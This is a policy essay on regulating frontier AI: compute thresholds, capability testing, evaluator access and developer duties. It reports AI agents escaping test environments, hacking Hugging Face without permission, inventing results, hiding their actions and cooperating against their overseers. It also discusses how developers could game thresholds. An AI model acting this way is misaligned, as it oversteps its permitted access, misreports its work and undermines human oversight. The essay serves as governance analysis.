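The supply of compute is also concentrated. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) explains that few companies can afford the huge data centers frontier training requires, and that such sites are hard to hide. Cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, so a regulator could check a developer's reported compute against the cloud company's records. The expense of frontier training also means that the rules don't apply to universities and small firms. OpenAI's chief executive said that GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop, and a company with that much to spend can probably afford some safety tests.

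### From an estimate to a legal duty

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed procedure. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it classifies models with such capabilities as having "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate the training compute. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

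One method starts from the hardware:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* the training time in seconds, *H* each chip's peak speed, and *U* the share of that speed the chips achieve. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40% of that speed. Together they do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach the EU threshold in about 29 days.

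The other method, which works for many large language models, needs only the number of parameters *P* and the number of training tokens *D*:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Training a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 15 trillion tokens, just under the threshold of 10²⁵, and about 1.2 × 10²⁵ on 20 trillion, just over it. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% in the reported figure, so a developer could honestly report 9 × 10²⁴ for a model that actually took 1.1 × 10²⁵.

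The rules on which computation to count can matter more than the formula. The total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of any non-public synthetic training data, even samples the developer discarded. It excludes safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a teacher model used for distillation. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then uses 2 × 10²⁴ to train a student, including the computation needed to generate the teacher's answers. The student counts as 2 × 10²⁴, a fifth of the threshold, although its abilities depend on 26 times as much computation. If the developer also put the teacher on the market, the rule would cover the teacher but still not the student.

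Developers should estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission, which may therefore learn of a model months before anyone can use it. If the estimate is below the threshold, they have to keep tracking the total, because their own later training adds to it.

Once a model is in the class, its developer must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, for example by submitting forecasts of its benchmark scores, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Citing safeguards doesn't help its case, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent.

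The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

### The thresholds in late 2026

The first compute threshold in force came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on taking office. California's governor had already vetoed a state bill, SB 1047, that combined the 10²⁶ figure with a minimum training cost of $100 million.

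Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law (Morrison Foerster, *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, 2026), so the American thresholds now in use come from the states.

| Law | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

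New York opened its registration portal on November 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Like California, it adds a size test, so some duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which will start in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

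A round of amendments to the Act left the EU threshold unchanged. The official text of AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, as it stood on July 27, 2026, still sets it at 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the threshold dates from 2023, and in April *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update. The Commission had not committed to one, although LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that listed a review among the year's priorities.

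A fixed compute threshold goes out of date as models use more compute and algorithms improve. The compute used for notable models grew tenfold about every year and a half between 2010 and 2024, so a threshold set above every existing model soon covers models well behind the frontier. It also increasingly misses new models as capable as those it originally covered, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given performance. Kembery cites an estimate that the compute language models need for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 13 months. If that has held since late 2023, a model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP then would need about 5 × 10²³ today, or anywhere from 9 × 10²² to 1.5 × 10²⁴ across the interval.

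Raising the threshold would fix the first problem but worsen the second. Some researchers would rather state the threshold in "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation, but there is no agreed way to calculate it.

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission expects that level to rise over time. A rising threshold keeps the number of regulated models manageable, but it is poorly suited to dangerous capabilities. A model that can write working attacks doesn't become harmless when a newer one writes better attacks, unless defenders have used the time to repair their systems.

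### By-products of training

Computing-power thresholds work better for capabilities that arise as by-products than for those that arise by the other routes, because unforeseen abilities tend to appear first in the largest general models, which are the ones a threshold covers. Early notification gives a regulator time to ask what the developer plans to test.

The amount of compute used to train a model doesn't indicate which abilities will appear. Even simple arithmetic, a skill that everyone knew to look for, took about five times as much compute to emerge in LaMDA as in GPT-3. A regulator who learns that a developer plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP can reasonably expect a strong model, but can't tell from that number whether it will be good at breaking into computers, because that depends on the training data and rewards.

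Narrow scientific models can also stay far below any practical compute threshold. Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold for biology to address this, but AlphaFold used only about a thousandth of that amount. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that a regulator would struggle to verify how much of a model's training data was biological, or to decide how much is enough for the lower threshold to apply. Compute is probably the wrong thing to measure for tools that need so little of it to train.

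### Assembled systems

Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and publishes the weights. The model is 20% below the EU threshold and far below the American ones. An integrator then fine-tunes it for one domain, using 1% as much compute:

8 × 10²⁴ + 8 × 10²² = 8.08 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The total is still below the threshold. But if the fine-tuning brings a compute-equivalent gain of 5, which was common among the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, the model now performs in that domain like one trained with far more:

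5 × 8 × 10²⁴ = 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is four times the threshold, and no one has had to notify anybody. The integrator's 1% is also far below the third of the original compute at which the Commission would start to treat it as the provider of a new model. A scaffold would be even less visible, because it can improve a system without any training.

A regulator could respond with a safety buffer, meaning a lower threshold that allows for later improvement. To allow for a fivefold gain, the EU would have to lower its threshold to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* estimates gains of up to 30-fold from current methods, which would mean a threshold of about 3 × 10²³. More than 200 models had already passed 10²³ when the article was written, so a buffer that large would cover many models that nobody will ever make dangerous. It would also treat a gain in one domain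 as if the whole model had improved.

The case for a buffer is stronger for open-weight models because anyone can keep training them. The article suggests a lower threshold for these models, at least for some duties.

The example understates the value of thresholds in one respect, because it starts from a model below the threshold. An integrator who wants the most capable system will usually start from a model well above it. The developer will already have had to test that model, and the tests may reveal much of what an integrator could build. In mid-2026, turning software flaws into working attacks usually took a frontier model, so a threshold would have covered the most important component. This protection weakens as algorithms improve and models need less training to gain the same ability.

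### Groups of agents

A collective capability has no training run of its own. If 10,000 agents run on one model, the law counts that model's training once, as it would for a single agent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a frontier developer's own models, which a threshold could cover. But no one could have predicted from the compute figure that about 1,200 copies would find a way to cooperate.

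Adding up the training compute of different models doesn't help either. Twelve models trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would total 9.6 × 10²⁵, close to the American threshold, but the total would be the same whether their agents worked together well or never exchanged a message. Such a group's capability comes from its orchestrator, its tools and the information its members share, none of which has to involve much training.

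### A filter with two kinds of error

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) argues that compute is a poor guide to capability and that capability is a poor guide to risk. Better data, fine-tuning and tools can improve a model without much extra training, and the harm it does depends partly on where people use it. Cohere develops language models, so it has a commercial interest in which models attract extra scrutiny, but the paper's general point is consistent with the evidence on post-training enhancements.

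Some of Cohere's evidence can't show that compute is a bad predictor, because it compares models by size, and a small model that beats a large one may have used more compute. Cohere shows that small models often beat large ones. For instance, Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. But compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Another model, six times larger, took only 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

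Cohere also objected that nobody had settled how to count FLOP. The Commission's guidelines largely settled this for Europe a year later, but Cohere's warning that developers might game a threshold still applies. For example, because the compute used to train a teacher model is excluded, a developer could keep a large teacher in-house and sell a student model that stays under the threshold.

Kembery questions the assumption behind thresholds that dangerous models will be expensive, few in number and trained in data centers that regulators can find. He calls this the "Big Compute" paradigm and describes five developments that could undermine it and that reinforce each other: small models, hidden models, models augmented with tools or better prompts, training spread across many scattered computers, and open weights. Frontier models may speed up the change by helping researchers find more efficient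 algorithms. He cites a projection that the cost of training to a given level will fall by a factor of 1,000 in five years, which would turn a $100 million training run into a $100,000 one.

Kembery wrote this in July 2024 and accepted that progress in small models might stall. Open-weight models can now build complete attacks, and criminals have put cheap models into effective scaffolds, so two of his five developments are well under way. Hidden training is harder to judge because successful attempts would leave little public evidence.

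In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) collected benchmark results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to reach an average score of 35% had fallen about tenfold in a year. For real cases of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes, Puri then estimated the computing power an attacker would need to generate the text, images and audio with models of under 30 billion parameters. Ten older data-center chips, which together cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would have been enough for every campaign in the study.

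The study shows that these attacks need little computing power, but not that they work. Puri acknowledges that models of this size may not yet be good enough for every campaign, and that developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks. Most of the harms also fall well short of the catastrophes that frontier laws are meant to prevent. But the study does rule out a lower limit on computing power as a simple remedy. Puri also measured ordinary uses, including protein research, spam filtering and call-center transcription, and each needed more computing power than any of the attacks. Lowering the limit would therefore stop hospitals and small businesses before it stopped the attackers.

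*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* accepts most of these limits but defends the threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", to be followed by tests of the model's abilities. On this view, it doesn't matter much that compute is an imprecise measure of risk, just as an airport metal detector is useful even though keys set off most of its alarms.

This is a good answer when a threshold covers a harmless model, because the developer loses some time and money on tests and, in Europe, can contest the classification. It is much weaker when a dangerous model falls below the threshold, because the model never triggers the tests that would reveal the danger. Kembery and Puri describe this kind of error. The Commission could correct it by using its power to designate smaller models, but only if someone first notices what the model can do.

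Replacing compute with a fuller measure would bring back the problems that compute was chosen to avoid. Watson's *Beyond Compute* proposes a score with 13 weighted factors, with training resources counting for only 7%. The others include autonomy, deceptiveness and how well a system's goals match human values. Regulators could not reliably measure some of these, least of all before training. The weights are also debatable. Scaffolding and tool use get only 4%, though they can matter a great deal for assembled capabilities. It seems better to keep compute as a simple filter and add other triggers for scrutiny.

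### Cloud customers and exported chips

Compute rules can go beyond training thresholds, because every use of AI needs chips that somebody has to supply. Executive Order 14110 also called for American cloud companies to check their foreign customers. On January 29, 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule limited to customers training a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The department suggested pre-training compute as one possible criterion for identifying such models. The order's revocation left the proposal's future uncertain.

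Such checks would work best against someone trying to train a frontier model in secret. With the chips in the earlier example, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes almost 7 million chip-hours, and a customer that large is hard to overlook. A determined customer could split the work between several providers or rent from a country with looser rules, but moving a run of that size is expensive and difficult.

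The same checks would probably miss the integrator who fine-tuned the smaller model. The fine-tuning takes about 56,000 chip-hours, or 100 chips for a little over three weeks, and many ordinary companies rent that much computing power.

Export controls act earlier, on the chips themselves. Puri notes that American officials have justified their controls by the dangers of "both AI training and inference at scale". Both need chips, so export controls have a broader reach than training thresholds. They can slow an integrator who wants to run thousands of agents as well as a developer who wants to train a model. But a customer abroad may still rent chips it can't buy. Both processors that Puri used as reference points, an older Nvidia data-center chip and one found in Apple desktop computers, were also free of export controls in January 2026, and either could handle a large share of the simulated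 attacks.

It is hard to tell how well the American controls have worked against China, their main target. Chinese companies have produced the best open-weight models despite the controls, and some of these models are only months behind the frontier. The controls may have lengthened that gap, which would still help defenders, but no one can observe how long it would have been without them.

### The compute needed to run agents

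Since a collective capability has no training run of its own, a regulator might try to measure the computation a group uses while it works. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project, whose agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, gives a sense of the scale. Running a model takes roughly 2 operations per parameter for each token, a third of the figure for training, because the model only has to produce an output and doesn't have to adjust its weights. OpenAI has not said how large the model was. If each token used 1 trillion parameters, the writing took

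2 × 10¹² × 1.3 × 10¹¹ = 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP

This is less than 3% of the EU's training threshold. The estimate leaves out the text the agents read, which could make it several times larger. Even so, a threshold designed for training would be much too high for groups of agents.

A lower threshold for running models would mostly identify successful products if it were based on total use. A popular chatbot can use more computation than its training did because millions of people ask it for recipes and help with homework. To find a group of agents, a regulator would have to know how much computation went into one task, and a cloud company can't easily tell that from a bill.

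The rate of use might be more informative. If the Navier–Stokes agents wrote at a steady pace for 88 hours, and their chips ran at 10% of the peak speed assumed earlier, they would have needed about 8,000 chips at once. A cloud company could reasonably ask a new customer why it wanted 8,000 chips for four days. It would have no reason to ask about the scan of the FreeBSD kernel, which found real flaws for less than $100. Nor could a cloud company question a developer that runs its agents in its own data center.

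## Duties placed on the developers of frontier models

Rules for developers can cover work a company does in its own data center, which checks by cloud providers would miss. These rules mostly require a company to publish how it manages risk, test its models for dangerous abilities, report incidents and let outsiders examine its work.

### State laws, a European code and a White House accord

California's SB 53, the first American law of this kind, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main provisions require developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, post a report before they offer a new frontier model to anyone else, send risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53*, 2025). The law also protects whistleblowers (Goodwin, 2025).

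SB 53 requires each large developer to write its own framework but does not prescribe any particular test. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its framework. The developer may change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, counted three states with laws on safety frameworks in August. It objects that no existing law requires a developer's precautions to be adequate, and says that all three leading developers have retreated from or worked around their own commitments in the past two years. Companies can do more than they promised, as Anthropic did when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview, but a rule that depends on a company's goodwill is weakest when the company is under commercial pressure.

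The law also defines an incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so California would probably require a report only if it fit the second category.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and the amended version closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. Both periods begin only when the developer discovers the incident.

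The RAISE Act also gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), so the state can add detail without passing another statute. An office in the department may accept federal rules in place of the state's incident reporting, according to Davis Polk. Federal policy could also weaken both laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of December 11, 2025, that tells agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a minimally burdensome national standard.

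In Europe, the AI Act sets the binding duties, and a code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to meet them. Companies that don't sign the code must show compliance another way. The code's safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk and lists four dangers to assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The chapter is more specific about testing than the American laws. Signatories must test a model with tools comparable to those a realistic attacker would use, and include open-ended tests that might reveal abilities nobody expected.

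Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord of September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no deadlines until the companies met officials on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the ones they agreed to. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

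According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to keep models from accessing digital systems "in unexpected ways". That describes the Hugging Face attack well. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and Z.ai and the other Chinese makers of leading open-weight models are not among the six companies.

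| Instrument | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Incident reports | Outside evaluators | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer chooses and describes them | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Not required, but large developers must disclose their role | In force |
| RAISE Act | The developer chooses and describes them | Within 72 hours | Not required | Starts January 1, 2027 |
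| EU code of practice | Required for four named risks, plus open-ended tests | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Required, with exceptions | Voluntary, but the Act's duties bind everyone |
| White House Accord | Monitoring of model safety | None among the dated promises | Auditor hired by December 31 | Voluntary |

### How a capability test works

Most safety frameworks rest on what Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls if-then commitments: if a model has a certain ability, the developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay the model if it doesn't. The ability that triggers the commitment is a tripwire. One of his six examples is the ability to greatly speed up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws. A test for it would go roughly like this:

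1. The developer describes how the ability could lead to harm. Karnofsky looks for threats with a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or a smaller but real chance of more than $100 billion.
2. It describes the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice, which he calls a limit eval. Here, the model might have to find and exploit new flaws in well-defended software.
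3. It designs a cheaper test that any model able to pass the limit eval should also pass, such as exploiting a known flaw.
4. It gives the model suitable tools, instructions and computing time, and switches off safeguards that would hide its ability.
5. It compares the result with a level set beforehand, then decides whether to run harder tests, add protections or delay the model.

If a model fails the easier test, that is reassuring, because a model that can't exploit a known flaw is unlikely to exploit an unknown one. A pass shows only that the developer needs a harder test. If the model also passes the limit eval, Karnofsky argues that the developer should assume a strong chance that it has crossed the tripwire. The model might still fail in the real world, but no practical test could determine whether it would.

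Developers can test for a dangerous ability even if they didn't plan to build it. Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to exploit software, but it was testing for that skill and found it. Testing from a list misses the abilities nobody thought to include. Karnofsky deliberately kept his list of tripwires short, partly by leaving out some abilities where another tripwire should give an early warning. A model that turned out to be very good at manipulating electricity markets, for example, might cross none of his six tripwires. Open-ended testing gives a developer some chance of noticing such a skill, but an instruction to "try anything" is hard to carry out or audit.

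Weak elicitation can hide even a listed ability, as a poorly matched scaffold did for GPT-5.4 on CORE-Bench. Testing with too few attempts can also hide one. If a model succeeds 2% of the time, a tester who runs it 20 times has a 67% chance of seeing no successes (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67), while an attacker may be able to make hundreds of attempts.

Strong elicitation brings a different danger, because the most capable version of a model may be tested with the fewest restraints. In July, OpenAI ran its hacking evaluation without the classifiers that normally block high-risk requests. This was sound testing practice, since the aim was to estimate the models' maximum ability. The models could reach the network only through a service for installing software packages, but they found an unknown flaw in that service. Removing safeguards makes a test more informative, but the developer then needs much better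 containment.

Timing is another weakness, because the developer tests a model with the tools available at the time, and an integrator may connect it to better ones a year later. Groups of agents are even harder to test. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately but exchanged messages, so one agent's score might have partly reflected what the others had found. A tester who assumes that agents work separately can therefore misjudge the individual agent and fail to assess the group.

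### What outside evaluators would need

Outside evaluators can catch mistakes that a company would rather not find, but only if they have enough access. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents broke out of test environments, invented results or tried to hide what they had done.

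After the Hugging Face attack, METR asked developers to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. Ideally, they could also retrain models with parts of the data removed to find which parts caused the problem. METR admits that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

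That list is a useful standard for judging the auditors under the White House Accord. An auditor could confirm from policy documents that a company has a safety team, but finding an ability the company has missed requires access to the model with safeguards off, plus time and computing power to try things the company didn't. The auditor would still face the same shortage of tests for unlisted abilities, although a second group of people will at least have different ideas about where to look.

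### Acting before a model reaches the dangerous level

Davidson and colleagues propose a safety buffer as one way to deal with later enhancements. A developer would activate its protections at a level of ability below the one it currently considers dangerous.

If a model becomes dangerous in some domain at an effective compute of *D*, and later enhancements could multiply its effective compute by up to *B*, protections should start at *D*/*B*. A larger buffer *B* extends protections to more models that outsiders could make dangerous, but also to more that would have stayed harmless.

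Time is one way to measure the downside. If effective compute at the frontier grows tenfold a year, as assumed in the earlier comparison of developers with integrators, new models cross *D*/*B* about log₁₀(*B*) years before they would reach *D* unaided.

| Largest enhancement the buffer allows for | How much earlier protections start |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.6 months |
| 5-fold | 8.4 months |
| 20-fold | 15.6 months |

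If no such enhancement turns up, the developer has spent those months guarding against a danger that didn't exist. The buffer is worthwhile for society if *p* × *H* > *c*, where *p* is the chance that a model inside the buffer later becomes dangerous and causes harm, *H* is the harm that protection would prevent, and *c* is the cost of protection. If *H* is $10 billion, Karnofsky's lower figure, and *c* is an invented $50 million, *p* only has to exceed 0.5%, so society would break even with 199 false alarms for every real one.

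The company might choose a smaller buffer than the public would want, because it pays most of the $50 million in lost sales while other people would suffer most of the $10 billion in damage. But *c* should include the benefits that users lose, which can be large. A model that finds software flaws also helps to repair them, so restricting it too early leaves some systems vulnerable for longer.

A developer can reduce the burden of a buffer by using light measures inside it, such as more frequent tests and closer monitoring, and saving more demanding ones for models near the tripwire. Google DeepMind's framework similarly mentions running early-warning tests more often, or changing the alert threshold, if progress makes its buffer inadequate. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* gave it only 25% for explaining how it accounts for post-training enhancements, because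 it doesn't specify which enhancements it considered or how it forecast them. According to the study, reasoning models make the problem worse because users can often improve them by buying more computation. Unless a developer explains the size of its buffer, outsiders can't judge whether it is cautious or merely token.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

A buffer still applies to one model at a time. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI laws should cover large developers as companies, rather than particular models or their uses. (Ball joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper, which does not represent government policy.) Under such a law, a company might have to secure its systems, keep a competent safety team and investigate incidents, whichever model was involved.

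California and New York base their heavier duties partly on a developer's revenue, but both laws cover only companies that train a model above a compute threshold. New York's amendments replaced a compute-based definition of "large frontier developer" with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Revenue is an imperfect measure of size, because a start-up with billions in investment and no customers could train a frontier model and escape the heavier duties.

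Company-wide duties are useful for by-product capabilities because nobody has to predict which model will gain which skill. A company that discovered a surprising ability halfway through training would already have staff responsible for dealing with it and a regulator to inform. But the duties don't make such abilities easier to detect, so the company would still depend on the same imperfect tests.

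The case for duties that apply before release is strongest for internal models. OpenAI reports that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that it never intended to release. A rule triggered by release would never have applied to it. SB 53 covers such models in part. It requires a public report only before a developer gives outsiders access to a new model, but its definition of catastrophic risk also covers developing, storing and using a model, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, which gives officials at least a chance to ask about a prototype.

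Company-based regulation does very little about outside integrators. The blogger who rebuilt AISLE's scanner used models small enough to run on one graphics card, and no sensible test of company size would cover such a person. A threshold low enough to do so would also subject thousands of ordinary software businesses to rules written for companies like OpenAI.

Caputo (2025) argues that regulators could focus on a few large companies as long as progress came from pre-training, but he sees growing evidence that this period is ending. If the same companies keep leading through reinforcement learning or large teams of agents, company-based rules would work better than rules tied to a single training run. If smaller firms take the lead, neither kind of rule would cover them.

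Lawfare describes another company-based plan, a self-regulatory organization that all frontier developers would have to join. Its rules would have the force of law, and members could appeal first to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. The executive branch is considering such a body. The organization could write detailed testing standards that no single company could weaken, which would address the complaint that companies choose their own promises. Critics fear that the industry would capture it or that its rules would be stifling, and the Lawfare proposal relies on careful governance design to prevent both. Integrators would still be outside the organization.

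### Was the Hugging Face attack foreseeable?

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of trouble in the preceding weeks, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. The state says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

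The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a role, because unfair-competition claims can draw on breaches of other laws. However, the citations suggest that general law may apply more readily to a developer's testing than a law written for catastrophes, which SB 53 defines as single incidents causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

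OpenAI says it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and correct its models' behavior. A spokesman objected that California's suit singles out the company for a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI has also conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

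The attack required an ability to break into well-protected systems, a willingness to do so without permission, and cooperation among hundreds of agents. The evidence on whether OpenAI should have foreseen these is different for each.

The models' ability to carry out the attack was the easiest part to predict. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that earlier tests had led experts to expect it, although the details would have been hard to guess. The AI Security Institute had found that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, could consistently take over a simulated company network, a task that would take human experts several days. Irregular, an AI security testing company, had seen the same model discover several unknown flaws in real products, including widely used software. Epoch AI published its analysis the day after OpenAI disclosed the attack, but the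 test results it relies on were older.

There were also warnings about the behavior. Epoch AI mentions a case in which the institute accidentally gave a model an impossible challenge, and the model tried to get into the system that ran the test. METR's report, with its 44 incidents, came out about two months before the attack. A developer that followed this work would have had good reason to expect that an agent might break out of a test to cheat.

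Cooperation on this scale was probably the hardest part to foresee, since the published benchmarks mostly tested agents working alone. But OpenAI didn't need to predict that about 700 agents would join the attack to know that its test environment should be able to contain a single agent. Its agents had also been helping each other since May, so the company's own records contained evidence of cooperation that no outsider had.

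OpenAI's point about other laboratories is a fair complaint about selective enforcement, since Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models also hacked real systems during testing. It is a much weaker argument about foreseeability, because a problem that every major laboratory has identified is hard to call a surprise. But Anthropic and Meta disclosed these incidents only after the attack, so the disclosures can't show what OpenAI should have known in early July.

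A foreseeability standard also discourages testing, because thorough tests and good records give plaintiffs evidence to use against a company, while a company that never looked can say it had no idea. A law that refers only to foreseeable risks therefore needs a separate duty to look for them. The duty to report incidents is similarly weak when a company is slow to notice them. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's agents had been misbehaving for a week or more before the company worked out that they had attacked Hugging Face. A 72-hour deadline is of little use to a victim if the clock starts that late.

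### What a developer can owe for abilities that others add

A developer has less guidance when the dangerous part of a system comes from someone else. SB 53 excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm. This test is easy to apply at the extremes, but many real systems will fall in between. If an attacker's scaffold relies on a frontier model to write a working exploit, the model has clearly contributed. If the attacker already has a published exploit and uses the model only to translate a ransom note, the model has hardly contributed.

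It seems reasonable to expect developers to test enhancements that are cheap and publicly known when they release a model. For a model that cost $100 million to train, testing one enhancement might cost 1% of that, roughly what the more expensive fine-tuning in Davidson and colleagues' review would cost. Testing ten enhancements separately would then cost $10 million. But enhancements can also work together, and testing all 45 pairs would add $45 million. Testing all 1,023 possible combinations would cost more than $1 billion. Developers can therefore be expected to make a serious effort to test the most likely combinations, but they can't promise that nobody will find a dangerous one they missed.

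A developer can owe a continuing duty for a model that runs on its own servers, because it can retest the model whenever a powerful new technique appears and restrict it if necessary. If the developer has published the weights, it can still warn people about a danger it discovers, but it has to meet most of its duty before release.

Developers cannot discover some dangers by testing a model alone, because those dangers depend on what other people connect it to. A criminal who connects the model to a stolen list of passwords, or an engineer who gives it control of a chemical plant's valves, knows something about the danger that the developer's tests cannot show.

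## Rules for those who combine, host and connect AI systems

Developers can't control what other people connect to their models, so some rules apply to the people who make the connections. A hypothetical system shows how much these rules cover.

Company A trains a language model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and publishes the weights under a free licence. Company B fine-tunes the model on security exercises, using 1% as much compute, and publishes the result. Programmer C gives away a scaffold that plans long tasks and retries steps that fail. Company D sells online tools, including a network scanner and a collection of known exploits. Cloud company E rents out computers. Security firm F combines these parts and runs the resulting system, with permission, against its clients' networks. That system can break into networks that none of its parts could break into alone.

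Hackers who breached several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026 apparently used similar parts. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, relays public accounts that the hackers combined an open-source hacking tool from China with a DeepSeek model.

### Who knows what and who owes what

| Party | What it knows | What it could stop | Duties under the EU's AI Act |
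|---|---|---|---|
| A, model developer | How the model did in A's own tests | Nothing, once the weights are out | Copyright policy and summary of training data, plus a written agreement with F if the system is high-risk |
| B, fine-tuner | Which skills it tried to add | Nothing, once the weights are out | Written agreement with F, if the system is high-risk, plus a model provider's duties if B crosses the one-third line |
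| C, scaffold writer | How the scaffold plans and retries | Only future versions | None |
| D, toolmaker | Who uses its tools and how often | Access to its tools | Written agreement with F, if the system is high-risk |
| E, cloud company | Who is paying and for how many chips | The whole system, until F rents elsewhere | Possibly a written agreement, if the system is high-risk |
| F, operator | The design and the targets | The whole system | Extensive, if the system is high-risk |

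F knows the most and can stop the system most easily, but that doesn't help if F is the one misusing it. E could also stop it, but a customer renting a hundred chips wouldn't stand out from its other customers.

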